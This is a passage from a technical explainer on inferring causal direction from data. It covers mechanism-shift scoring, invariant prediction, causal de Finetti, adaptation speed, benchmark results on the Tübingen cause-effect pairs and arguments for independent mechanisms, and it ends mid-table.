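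Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) develop this idea for any number of variables in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. They first prove that when X causes Y, a change in either mechanism changes both reverse factors. The proof assumes faithfulness, which excludes coincidences such as a new kit that detects 72% of cases and gives false positives to 22% of healthy people, but leaves the overall rate of positive results at exactly 27%.

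Perry and colleagues hypothesise that environments differ because some, but not all, of their mechanisms differ. They therefore score each candidate graph by counting how many of its factors differ between each pair of environments and adding up the counts. They choose the graph with the lowest total.

We can compare three of the earlier situations in pairs: the original population, the epidemic, and the original population with the better kit. With the disease first, the original situation differs from each of the other two in one factor, and those two differ from each other in both factors, for a total of four differences. With the test first, both factors differ in every pair, for a total of six.

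Comparing the three populations in pairs matters because every factor varies somewhere among them, in both directions of factorisation. Checking only whether each factor varies across all three therefore doesn't show which direction is causal.

The true graph never scores worse than another graph, but it can tie. If each mechanism differs between two environments with probability ρ, independently of the others, then with n environments and g graphs in the Markov equivalence class, the probability that the true graph is the only winner in its class is at least

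$$1 - g\,\big(1 - \rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor},$$

where the half brackets mean rounding down. For the two graphs of the disease and the test, with ρ = 0.5 and 20 environments, this is 89%. The guarantee grows much more slowly when ρ is close to 0 or 1, because a pair of environments is most useful when one mechanism changes and another doesn't.

In simulations with six variables and perfectly accurate tests, Perry and colleagues recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments, while a method that pooled the data recovered only the equivalence class. They also applied their score to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows agreed with an established network, and the rest were arrows whose direction biologists dispute or that may belong to loops.

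They acknowledge that the hypothesis is hard to check, and the score can fail no matter how many environments are available. If every study selects its records by test result, as in the earlier example, and the studies differ only in the share of positives they include, the score favours T → D. Perry and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every environment comes from changes to the mechanisms. They also assume that any confounder stays constant within an environment.

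### Predictors that keep working

Weaker assumptions suffice when a researcher wants only the direct causes of one variable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with the target's own mechanism. They test every set of possible predictors for this stability and report only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

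In the earlier example, a doctor prescribes a drug to half of the patients who test positive and to nobody else. Let the prescription be the target, with the disease and the test result as possible predictors. If the environments include both an epidemic and a new kit, the results are:

| Predictors | Epidemic | New kit |
|---|---|---|
| None | changes | changes |
| Disease | stable | changes |
| Test | stable | stable |
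| Disease and test | stable | stable |

Two sets of variables are stable across all the changes, and only the test result belongs to both, so the method returns it as a direct cause. If the epidemic were the only change, the set containing only the disease would also be stable. No variable would then belong to all three stable sets, so the method would return no direct causes.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set in at most 5% of samples, the true set of direct causes passes its test in at least 95% of them. Whenever it passes, the method reports only direct causes. This guarantee doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of what changed between the environments.

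The researcher has to know that the target's mechanism stayed the same. If the doctor became more generous with the drug during the epidemic, even the true set would fail. Perry and colleagues point out that nobody can build a whole graph by applying the method to each variable in turn, because every mechanism would have to stay the same, and then the environments would not differ.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with experiments in which biologists disabled genes. The activity of one gene varied much more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells. But among cells in which a second gene was equally active, the first gene's activity did not differ significantly between the experiments and undisturbed cells. The second gene alone is therefore a possible set of causes of the first gene's activity.

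### Two patients from each hospital

The methods so far need enough data from each environment to estimate its distribution. But if there are many environments, two observations from each can be enough to reveal the pattern. The explanation depends on a property called exchangeability.

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable observations can also be dependent. Suppose we visit a hospital without knowing how common a disease is among its patients. The order in which we meet the patients doesn't matter, but each ill patient makes it more likely that the prevalence is high, and therefore that another patient is ill. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables has the same joint distribution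 as one produced by first drawing a hidden number θ, like the prevalence in the hospital, and then making independent draws that each come up 1 with probability θ.

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extend the theorem to pairs. Let (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂), … be an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs of binary variables. Suppose also that, for every n,

$$(Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \text{ is independent of } X_{n+1} \text{ given } (X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

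Then there are a hidden number θ and a hidden pair of numbers ψ, independent of each other, such that

$$P(\text{first } N \text{ pairs}) = \left[\int \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid \theta)\,d\mu(\theta)\right] \times \left[\int \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid x_i, \psi)\,d\nu(\psi)\right].$$

For patients in a hospital, θ is the prevalence and ψ contains the test's two rates of positive results. The distributions μ and ν describe how θ and ψ vary between hospitals. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) state in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* that the converse also holds, so the condition is equivalent to θ and ψ being independent.

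With X as the cause, the condition is that past effects don't help to predict the next cause once we know the past causes. Suppose that, among many hospitals, half have a disease prevalence of 10% and half 50%. Independently of that, half use a test kit with a false-positive rate of 20% and half a kit with 5%, and both kits detect 90% of cases. We examine two patients from each hospital. If the first patient is healthy, the second is ill with probability 0.243, whatever the first patient's test result, because that result is evidence only about the kit, and the kit is independent of the prevalence.

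If the test result T instead caused the disease D, the first patient's health would not help to predict the second patient's result once we knew the first patient's result. In fact, when the first patient tests positive, the second tests positive with probability 0.46 if the first is ill and 0.35 if the first is healthy. A healthy patient with a positive result suggests a low prevalence and a poor kit, and the overall rate of positive results depends on both. The data are therefore inconsistent with T → D.

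This comparison is impossible with only one patient per hospital, because each patient is then an independent draw from a single averaged table. That table has a prevalence of 30%, a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 12.5%, and both factorisations fit it. A million patients from one hospital wouldn't help either, because they would all come from the same distribution.

The separable priors in the previous section's Bayesian methods described what a researcher believed. Here μ and ν describe how hospitals actually differ, so data can contradict their independence. For instance, if the hospitals with more disease always bought the better kit, a healthy first patient's positive result would lower the chance that the second patient was ill from 26% to 15%. The condition would then fail in both directions. If it holds in only one direction, we must still assume that the true mechanisms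 vary independently to conclude that this direction is causal.

As Guo and colleagues increased the number of simulated environments from 100 to 4,000, with two observations in each, the share of correct directions rose to 100%. Larger graphs need far more environments, and for four variables they used 100,000. Reizinger and colleagues prove that only one of the two mechanisms has to vary. If every hospital used the kit with 20% false positives, the two probabilities in the reverse comparison would be 0.50 and 0.37. If every hospital had a prevalence of 10% instead, they would be 0.20 and 0.24.

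Guo, Zhang and colleagues show in *Do Finetti* (2024) that, with exchangeable data whose mechanisms vary between environments, other observations from the same environment help to predict an intervention's effect. If we cured a patient in a randomly chosen hospital, that patient would test positive with probability 0.125. If we had already seen a healthy patient there test positive, the probability would be 0.17, because the hospital probably uses the poorer test kit. If all patients came from one population with a known distribution, the other patient's result would not change the prediction.

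### When every noise distribution changes

Changes need not be sparse to reveal a causal direction. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) let the noise of every variable change at once but require the functions that connect the variables to stay fixed. They prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are then enough to identify the causal graph, however many variables it has.

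Take two continuous variables with X₂ = f(X₁, N), where we could calculate the noise N if we knew f and the values of X₁ and X₂. In any environment, the log density of the pair is the log density of X₁, plus the log density of N, plus a term that depends only on f. That last term is the same everywhere, so it disappears when we subtract one environment's log density from another's. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the pair in the three environments, and let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the densities of N. Differentiating by x₂ gives

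$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\left[\log p_0 - \log p_e\right] = \frac{\partial n}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{d}{dn}\left[\log q_0(n) - \log q_e(n)\right], \qquad e = 1, 2.$$

The factor ∂n/∂x₂ still depends on the unknown function, but it is the same for both auxiliary environments, so dividing the equation for e = 1 by the equation for e = 2 cancels it. The ratio then depends only on N and is therefore independent of X₁. If we differentiate by x₁ instead, the ratio generally depends on both X₁ and N, so it also depends on X₂. A researcher can calculate both ratios from the observed densities and identify the effect as the variable whose ratio is independent of the other variable.

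The result rests on these assumptions:

- the graph has no loops, and there are no confounders or selection effects
- the functions are smooth and the same in every environment, and the noise can be worked out from the observed values
- a version of faithfulness holds
- the noise distributions differ enough between the environments, and this must be true for every variable

The second assumption allows far more functions than additive noise does, but it excludes the medical test, because a healthy person with a positive result could have had any noise value below 0.2. The last assumption is nearly the opposite of sparse change, since it fails if any variable's noise stays the same. Montagna and Locatello show that a researcher can detect such a violation from data, but they leave open how much of the graph the researcher could still learn.

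An algorithm for finding a causal order was tested on simulated data with normal noise and 3,000 observations per environment. On average, half of the data came from linear mechanisms. On a scale where 0 is a perfect causal order and 1 is the worst, the algorithm's average error rose from about 0.1 for three variables to 0.3 for twenty. Methods that rely on a single environment did no better than a random order. The algorithm is a check on the theory and is not yet recommended for real data.

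### How fast each factorisation adapts

If the causal factorisation has fewer factors to update after a change, a program that uses it might learn the new environment from fewer examples. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) propose inferring causal direction by comparing how quickly different factorisations adapt.

They argue by counting parameters. Suppose a cause and its effect each have N possible values, and only the distribution of the cause changes. A model that uses the causal factorisation then has to relearn N − 1 parameters, while one that uses the reverse factorisation has to relearn all N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 parameters versus 99. They trained both models on the same distribution, changed the distribution of the cause, and adapted both to new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs with N = 10,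 the model with the causal factorisation typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because with enough data both models fit the new distribution equally well.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found the argument incomplete. The usual learning method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all the parameters slightly after each example. The standard limits on its error depend mainly on the squared distance between the parameters' old and new values, not on how many parameters need to change.

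When the cause changes, the parameters still move a shorter distance in the causal factorisation. For the disease and the test, the natural parameters are log odds, the logarithms of p/(1 − p). When the prevalence rises from 10% to 50%, its log odds rise by 2.2. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of disease rise by the same 2.2 both among people who test positive and among people who test negative. In the reverse factorisation, two parameters therefore rise by 2.2, and P(T) changes as well. Le Priol and colleagues prove more generally that if each variable has K values, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse factorisation.

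When the effect changes, either factorisation can be closer. Suppose the laboratory stops testing and marks a random share of the reports as positive:

| Change | Squared distance, disease first | Squared distance, test first |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rises to 50% | 4.8 | 11.1 |
| Random results, half positive | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Random results, a tenth positive | 20.0 | 8.0 |

In the last row, only one causal mechanism changes, but its parameters change a lot, mostly because the detection rate falls from 90% to 10%. In the reverse factorisation, both factors change, but by less.

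Le Priol and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 20 values per variable. When they drew the causal mechanisms from flat priors, the causal factorisation adapted faster to changes in the cause and the reverse factorisation adapted faster to changes in the effect. The causal factorisation had the larger advantage, so it was faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common. But flat priors favour one direction even without a change of environment. With a Dirichlet prior that treats both directions alike, the causal factorisation was only slightly faster after changes in the cause, and neither was consistently faster after changes in the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) likewise reports that causal models adapt only slightly faster than other modular models.

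How fast a factorisation adapts is therefore a less reliable guide to causal direction than how many of its factors change. If a laboratory starts marking a tenth of its reports as positive at random, one factor changes in the causal factorisation and both change in the reverse one. Counting changed factors therefore favours the true direction even where the reverse factorisation would adapt faster. However, counting requires enough data from each environment to tell a changed factor from an unchanged one, whereas Bengio and colleagues designed their method for environments with only a handful of examples.

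## How well do these ideas hold up on real data?

Most of the tests so far used simulated data, where the researcher chooses the mechanisms and so knows the causal direction. Simulations can't show whether real mechanisms have additive noise or short separate descriptions. Testing that requires real pairs of variables whose causal direction is already known, and nearly all researchers use the same collection, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs.

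### An answer key without experiments

*Distinguishing Cause from Effect Using Observational Data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the *Database with cause-effect pairs* that has 100 pairs from 37 data sets, in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine, engineering and economics. The online database has since grown to 108 pairs. Each pair is a set of joint measurements of two variables, usually at least a few hundred measurements. One pair gives the altitude and average temperature of 349 German weather stations, and another gives the age and shell weight of abalones, a type of sea snail. A method receives the measurements without the variable names and has to infer which variable is the cause.

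For many pairs of variables, nobody can run the experiment that would settle the causal direction. Mooij and colleagues therefore chose pairs where the direction seemed clear from the meaning of the variables, and they often justify it with an imaginary intervention. For example, they take altitude to cause temperature because lifting a thermometer with a balloon would change the temperature it records, but heating a weather station would not change its altitude. Age is harder to treat this way because nobody can set it, so they count waiting as the intervention. A snail grows longer as time passes, but surgically changing its length would not change its age. However, the dataset contains the number of rings in the shell rather than age itself, and they concede that changing a snail's length might change its number of rings.

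Other answers are easier to doubt. Heavier cars use more fuel, but designers also give them more powerful engines, which Mooij and colleagues call a strong selection bias. Three pairs consist of the stock returns of Hong Kong companies, such as Hang Seng Bank and HSBC, and news about the local economy could easily move both stocks in a pair. The methods assume no confounders, selection effects or feedback loops, so pairs like these may not test them fairly. The database's maintainers don't guarantee that every stated direction is correct.

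The pairs are also not independent. Seven compare the age of the same abalones with their length, diameter, height and four kinds of weight. These measurements are strongly correlated, so a method that gets one of the seven pairs right will probably get them all right. Eight more pairs compare the latitude of a country's capital with life expectancy, for men and for women in four successive periods. Mooij and colleagues correct for this by weighting the pairs so that the weights within each data set add up to one. Each abalone pair counts as a seventh of a pair, and the whole collection counts as 37 pairs instead of 100.

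### The first large comparison

Mooij and colleagues ran 37 methods on the pairs, most of them variants of the additive-noise and information-geometric approaches. The original additive-noise method was among the best overall. It chose the right direction for 63 ± 10% of the weighted pairs, and another additive-noise variant did so for 69 ± 10%.

These results are weak evidence. Tossing a coin for each of 37 independent pairs would give at least 23 right answers, or 62%, about 9% of the time. If all 37 methods were no better than chance, we would expect three or four of them to do that well. Mooij and colleagues estimate that, with so many methods compared, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 weighted pairs to be statistically significant. They concluded that collecting more pairs was more urgent than inventing more methods.

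The additive-noise method also gave similar results under very different conditions. Its main variants scored between 63% and 85% on the real pairs and on four simulated collections. The simulated noise was not additive, the measurements contained errors, and one collection had confounders, so the method seems to tolerate some violations of its assumptions.

The information-geometric method was much less reliable. Earlier studies had reported accuracies of around 80% on smaller versions of the collection, but on the larger one its standard versions did only somewhat better than chance. With one choice of scaling, even that advantage disappeared when Mooij and colleagues added noise a billionth as large as each variable's standard deviation. Noise this small is irrelevant to the relationship between altitude and temperature, but it affects these versions because they use the logarithms of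 the gaps between neighbouring values. Rounding makes many real measurements identical, and the noise turns these ties into tiny gaps with very large negative logarithms. Mooij and colleagues call the method's apparent success on the real pairs "somewhat of a mystery".

### Scores that take confidence into account

Later comparisons mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which is higher when a method is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a method gives each pair a score that is positive for X → Y, negative for Y → X, and further from zero when the method is more confident. The AUC is the probability that a random pair in which X is the cause gets a higher score than a random pair in which Y is the cause, which is 50% for guessing.

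For example, suppose the scores are 3 and −1 for two pairs in which X is the cause, and −2 and 0.5 for two pairs in which Y is the cause. Two of the four decisions are right, so the accuracy is 50%. If we compare each X-cause pair with each Y-cause pair, the X-cause pair has the higher score in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 75%. The two wrong decisions were the least confident ones in their groups. The original additive-noise method also has a higher AUC than accuracy on the real pairs, at 74% and 63%.

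Dhir and colleagues compared their Bayesian model with nine other methods or groups of methods. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for five of the ten on the Tübingen pairs and on three synthetic collections:

| Method | Tübingen | CE-Gauss | CE-Multi | CE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear non-Gaussian | 31.1 | 72.2 | 62.3 | 3.3 |
| Information-geometric | 63.1 | 16.0 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Additive noise | 63.9 | 90.7 | 25.5 | 87.8 |
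| Post-nonlinear | 73.8 | 84.7 | 51.7 | 75.6 |
| Bayesian model | 78.3 | 89.3 | 97.7 | 98.9 |

The ranking changes because each synthetic collection fits some methods' assumptions and violates others. CE-Gauss contains additive noise, so the additive-noise method does very well on it. The information-geometric method assumes almost no noise, and of the three collections it does well only on CE-Multi. The Bayesian model rules out far fewer mechanisms in advance, and it is the only method in the table that scores well everywhere.

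The linear method's AUC of 3.3% on CE-Net is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and reversing all its answers would give 96.7%. The method detects a real difference between the two directions but gets the direction wrong, much as DirectLiNGAM did every time for curves. Few of the relationships in these collections are linear, which Dhir and colleagues give as the reason for the method's poor results. A researcher with a single real data set doesn't know the true direction, and so can't tell whether to follow a strong signal or reverse it.

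### The same method, different scores

Dhir and colleagues took most of the scores for older methods from an earlier published comparison. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, ran several of these methods again on the Tübingen pairs, and they ran a larger set in their 2026 paper on compression. The AUCs from the three papers often disagree:

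| Method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear non-Gaussian | 31.1 | 50.0 | – |
| Additive noise | 63.9 | 44.7 | 61.9 |
| Post-nonlinear | 73.8 | 41.3 | – |
| Information-geometric | 63.1 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Small neural networks (CGNN) | 76.6 | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| Size of prediction errors (RECI) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 76.4 |

Some of the differences have known causes. In 2025 Brogueira and Figueiredo replaced the additive-noise method's independence test with a faster one, and in 2026 they limited the neural networks to 30 seconds per pair. But the post-nonlinear method went from third best in the 2024 comparison to worse than guessing in the 2025 one. Each of its scores applies only to one program, with its own curve fitting, independence test and settings.

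Brogueira and Figueiredo's own lossy-compression method has the highest AUC in the 2026 comparison, at 82.0%. SLOPE, a description-length method from 2017, is second at 80.5%, but it is more accurate than the new method (73.3% versus 71.9%).

A lead of 1.5 points is weak evidence that the new method is better, because Mooij and colleagues put the uncertainty of their AUC at 5 points. The new method also needs a rule for the width of histogram bars, and Brogueira and Figueiredo tried four standard ones. They prefer, sensibly, the rule that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives 82.0%, while the other three give between 74.7% and 76.3%, so the choice of rule changes the result by more than the 1.5 points between the top two methods.

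They left Dhir and colleagues' model out of the comparison because it trains on the data used to evaluate it, which seems too strict. As Dhir and colleagues describe it, the model fits the observations in each pair without being told which variable is the cause, as every curve-fitting method does. A better reason for caution is that researchers have developed all the recent methods with the same hundred or so pairs in mind for more than a decade, so the best scores probably overstate how well the methods would do on new pairs. The information-geometric method's score fell from 80% as the collection grew, which suggests that this can happen.

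Success in simulations is an even poorer guide to performance on real data. On one synthetic collection with multiplicative noise, two rival description-length methods, bQCD and LCUBE, have an AUC of 100%, while SLOPE has 1.1% and the new method has 0.9%. On the real pairs the order reverses, with 71.1% for bQCD and 58.0% for LCUBE. Brogueira and Figueiredo explain that a method's assumptions are easier to match to a synthetic collection than to real data.

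### Clues from the way people measure

A method can also find the right direction for reasons that have little to do with mechanisms. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues drew attention to one such clue, the scale of the variables in simulated data. Suppose X has variance 1, and

$$Y = X + N_Y, \qquad Z = Y + N_Z,$$

where both noise terms are independent and also have variance 1. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 3. Someone who simply sorted the variables by variance would recover the causal order without looking at a single conditional distribution. Many simulations add noise at each step in this way, so a method that is sensitive to variance can do well on them and learn nothing that carries over to real data.

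With real measurements, the variances depend on the units. The German weather stations lie between 0 and 2,960 metres above sea level, and temperature falls by roughly one degree per 100 metres, or about 30 degrees over the whole range. Altitude varies far more than temperature if it is measured in metres and far less if it is measured in kilometres, so sorting by variance would give opposite causal orders for the same stations. Following Reisach and colleagues, Dhir and colleagues normalise every data set before they compare directions. Mooij and colleagues had already done the same.

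Rescaling a variable removes its units but not the shape of its distribution. One of the best information-geometric variants on the Tübingen pairs only divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and calls the variable with the larger ratio the cause. The ratio is about 0.29 for a variable spread evenly over its range, and about 0.15 for a thousand values from a normal distribution. On the simulated pairs, this rule did no better than chance.

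The rule may have picked up something true about causes, but the measurement schedule could also explain why it gets the direction right for some of the pairs. The causes in these pairs include the hour of the day and the day of the year, which are evenly spread because somebody took measurements at regular intervals.

Brogueira and Figueiredo also note that the causes in the collection are more often discrete than the effects, as when ages are rounded to whole years. A method could therefore gain an advantage just by favouring the variable with fewer distinct values. To check their own method, they tested it on only the pairs in which both variables had at least a third as many distinct values as there were observations. Its AUC was 84.5%, so its success doesn't depend on discrete causes, although these pairs carry only 39% of the total weight.

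### Are the observations independent draws?

Nearly all these methods treat the observations in a pair as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) argue that it is usually more realistic to treat them as exchangeable, like patients from a hospital where the prevalence of a disease is unknown. Their argument concerns individual observations within a pair, such as snails or weather stations, not the relation between different pairs.

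They went through the collection and asked whether some unmeasured variable with an unknown distribution affects each outcome. They suggest genes for the abalones, and latitude and longitude for altitude and temperature. On this basis they classify 74.4% of the pairs as exchangeable. Another 15.3% are time series, such as indoor and outdoor temperatures, where the order matters. The remaining 10.3% have no obvious hidden variable and come from laboratory set-ups, such as one that measures a ball's speed at the start and end of a track.

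Whether a pair counts as exchangeable or independent in this scheme depends on what the analyst knows. All the abalones came from one population with one distribution of genes, even if nobody knows it. A Tübingen pair is therefore like a single hospital in the earlier example, where even a million patients could not reveal the causal direction. Brogueira and Figueiredo accept that nobody can test the condition in the causal de Finetti theorem on one exchangeable sequence, so the new description adds no evidence about any particular pair's direction.

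They also make a practical argument, using a synthetic collection in which they drew a new hidden distribution and a new function, of one of eight kinds, for each pair. They then weighted the different kinds of pair so that nine existing methods would score about the same on this collection as on the Tübingen pairs. When they left a method out of the weighting, its AUC on the two collections differed by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 21 points for four older synthetic collections. A neural network trained only on pictures of the synthetic pairs reached an average AUC of 71.4% on the real ones, though the result varied considerably with the network's random starting values.

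This is a respectable score for a program trained without any real pairs, but the training data were not independent of those pairs. Brogueira and Figueiredo had fitted the weights to them, and chose one of the fit's settings by how well the network performed. It's also doubtful that exchangeability explains the score. Once their procedure has drawn a function and the hidden distributions, it generates the observations independently. Mooij and colleagues' simulations do the same, with a new random function for every pair, so they are exchangeable in the same sense. The closer match more likely comes from the choice of functions and the weights.

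### When do unlabelled data help?

The independence of mechanisms can also be tested when the causal direction is already known, because it then predicts when extra data should be useful.

In semi-supervised learning, a program learns to predict a target using a few labelled examples (inputs with their targets) and many unlabelled ones (inputs alone). The unlabelled examples improve the estimate of P(input), which can improve the prediction only if P(input) is informative about P(target | input).

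The earlier transmitter's low and high signals produce voltages around 8 and 12. Suppose an engineer wants to infer the signal from the voltage but knows the signal for only two measurements, a low one at 8.9 volts and a high one at 12.5. A boundary halfway between them, at 10.7, would be too high. A million unlabelled voltages would form two peaks with a dip at 10, where the boundary belongs, and the two labels would then be enough to show which peak is which. If the engineer instead wants to predict the voltage from the signal, a million more signals without voltages would not help, just as the earlier survey of a million untested people did not help in judging the test.

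Schölkopf and colleagues concluded in 2012 that unlabelled inputs should not help when the inputs are causes of the target, because P(input) is then the distribution of the cause and P(target | input) is the mechanism. Unlabelled inputs can help when the inputs are effects, because these two distributions are then the factors of the reverse factorisation, which may share information. They tested this by sorting tasks by causal direction and reanalysing published comparisons of learning with and without unlabelled data. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) report in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that the results supported the prediction.

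In 2021, Zhijing Jin and colleagues extended the test to language, where the causal direction depends on how people produced the data. If a translator turned English sentences into French, the English text is the cause, even when a program later learns to translate the French back into English. Jin and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred published results on semi-supervised learning and found them consistent with the same prediction.

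Many real tasks have inputs of both kinds. A doctor may diagnose a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and from symptoms and tests, which are effects. Let C be the causes, E the effects and Y the disease. The prediction the doctor needs is

$$P(y \mid c, e) = \frac{P(y \mid c)\,P(e \mid y, c)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid c)\,P(e \mid y', c)}.$$

Suppose we want to predict a disease Y from its causes C and its effects E. Bayes' rule gives P(y | c, e) = P(y | c) P(e | c, y) / P(e | c), and the denominator can be estimated from unlabelled records. Those records also tell us about P(C), but P(C) isn't in the formula, and independent mechanisms make it uninformative about the factors that are. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that unlabelled data is useful only for what it shows about how the effects depend on the causes. If a test almost always agreed with the disease, for example, a million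 records of age and test result would be nearly as good as a million diagnoses for learning how the disease depends on age. The researchers built learning algorithms on this idea, and their experiments with synthetic and medical data supported it.

Unlabelled causes can sometimes help despite this prediction. They show which inputs are common, and von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this can improve the estimate of a program's average error, even though it reveals nothing about the mechanism. A program that can't fit the whole curve may then do better by fitting it well where most inputs lie.

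The theory also doesn't imply that unlabelled effects must help. Programs usually use them by assuming that examples in the same cluster have the same label, and where that is wrong, unlabelled data can make the predictions worse. The reviews of published results can't fully separate the influence of causal direction from that of other differences between tasks. For example, recognising a handwritten digit means predicting a cause, because the writer's intention produces the image, but such images also happen to cluster by digit. The evidence is therefore consistent with the independence of mechanisms but isn't a very severe test of it.

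### Text read backwards

Two directions of prediction can also differ for reasons other than causation. Language models usually learn to predict each word, or piece of a word, from those before it. In 2024 Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models forwards and backwards on the same text and found that the forward models reached slightly but consistently lower losses. The loss is the average −log P per piece of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

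With exact probabilities, the two directions would perform equally well, because both are chain-rule factorisations of the same joint distribution. The medical table gives a small example. For a person who is ill and tests positive, predicting the disease first takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits, and then predicting the test takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. Predicting the test first takes 1.89 bits, and then predicting the disease takes 1.58 bits. Both totals are 3.47 bits. The gap between the language models must therefore come from how well they learned the two sets of conditionals, not from the distribution of the text.

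Even if text is easier to predict forwards than backwards, earlier words may not cause later ones. A writer often knows the conclusion before writing the first sentence, and one direction can be easier to learn because it needs less computation. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product is extremely hard. If someone picks the primes and multiplies them, the easy prediction runs from cause to effect. If someone instead picks the product from a list and has a computer search for its factors, the product is the cause of what the computer prints, so the easy prediction runs from effect to cause. Both procedures can give exactly the same joint distribution.

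## Why should mechanisms be independent, and when are they not?

A method that relies on independent mechanisms can be no more reliable than that assumption. The usual argument for the assumption is based on how the mechanisms arose. For example, a disease spreads through contact between people, while a test's accuracy depends on chemistry that a manufacturer settled in a laboratory. If neither process affected the other, we have no reason to expect that knowing the prevalence would help us predict the error rates.

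### Initial states and final states

*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) turns this argument into a postulate about physical systems. If a system's initial state s is prepared without knowledge of the mechanism that will act on it, then s and the mechanism share no algorithmic information, up to a constant. The postulate doesn't cover the final state, because by then the mechanism has acted.

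From this they derive a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. In place of the usual entropy they use the Kolmogorov complexity K of the system's exact state. Suppose the dynamics D never takes two different states to the same one. Someone who knows D can then calculate the final state D(s) from s, and s from D(s), so the two are equally hard to describe. Since s is independent of D, knowing D doesn't shorten the description of s. Up to a constant, therefore,

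$$K(s) = K(s \mid D) = K(D(s) \mid D) \leq K(D(s)).$$

The last step holds because extra knowledge never makes the shortest description longer. The final state is at least as complex as the initial one.

If 64 gas particles in a 32 by 32 grid of cells fill a square block in one corner, we can describe their arrangement in about 6 bits, because we need only the block's height and width. A typical scattered arrangement takes about 340 bits. Dynamics that moved such an arrangement into the corner block would have to share more than 300 bits of information with it, like a machine built to collect particles from those particular cells.

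To get from here to cause and effect, Janzing and colleagues consider many copies of a system, each in its own surroundings. The cause is a copy's initial state and the effect is its final state. The distribution of the cause depends only on the initial states, and the distribution of the effect given the cause depends only on the dynamics and the surroundings. If the initial states share no information with the dynamics and surroundings taken together, the two distributions share none either, because a short calculation can't create shared information. (A patient's age belongs to the surroundings of a medical test, so if age also affects who is ill, the premise fails.)

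In one example, particles fly straight at a wall with an uneven surface. Each particle crosses a line in front of the wall at height x on the way in and at height y on the way out. The incoming heights contain no information about the wall, but the outgoing heights bunch up in places that depend on its shape. If the incoming heights are evenly spread, the outgoing ones are less so, and the entropy of the heights falls. Inferring the direction of time by assuming that entropy rises would therefore give the wrong answer.

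The derivation yields a direction only because it assumes that nobody matched the initial state to the mechanism. This assumption is very plausible for particles and walls, but much less so when a person who understands the mechanism sets the initial state.

### A flagpole and its shadow

Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, applies the same asymmetry to an old problem in the philosophy of science. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the angle of the sun, and we can calculate the height from the shadow and the angle. Yet the height explains the shadow, and not the other way round. The philosopher Carl Hempel attributed this difference to human psychology.

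Woodward instead looks for a difference in the world, and finds it in which quantities vary independently. A 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres when the sun is at 30 degrees, 10 metres at 45 degrees and 5.8 metres at 60 degrees. The pole's height is independent of the sun's angle. But if the shadow's length and the sun's angle caused the height, they would have to change together all day to keep the pole 10 metres tall, with nothing connecting them.

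The causal direction can come from the physical setup rather than from the law that relates the variables. For example, the same gas law holds in a rigid container and in a cylinder with a movable piston. In the rigid container, the walls fix the volume and a heat bath fixes the temperature, so volume and temperature cause the pressure. In the cylinder, a weight on the piston fixes the pressure, so pressure and temperature cause the volume.

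Woodward defines causes by interventions, which gives another reason to expect independence. Intervening on a cause requires a way of setting it that is separate from the relation between the cause and its effect. If such a way exists, the values of the cause and that relation probably don't constrain each other.

An effect doesn't always show traces of its mechanism, though. A roulette wheel turns uneven throws into evenly spread numbers, so a method that takes the more even variable to be the cause would get the direction wrong. Woodward replies that the wheel does this for a very wide range of throws, so nobody has tuned it to one croupier. That is right, but confirming it requires observing the throws and results of several croupiers.

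### A clinic that chooses its cut-off

Suppose a test measures the level of some substance in the blood, and a clinic reports a positive result when the level is above a cut-off. A low cut-off catches 90% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy, as in the original example. A high cut-off catches only 60% of the ill but clears 98% of the healthy. The clinic uses whichever makes fewer errors:

| Cut-off | Error rate at 10% prevalence | Error rate at 50% prevalence |
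|---|---|---|
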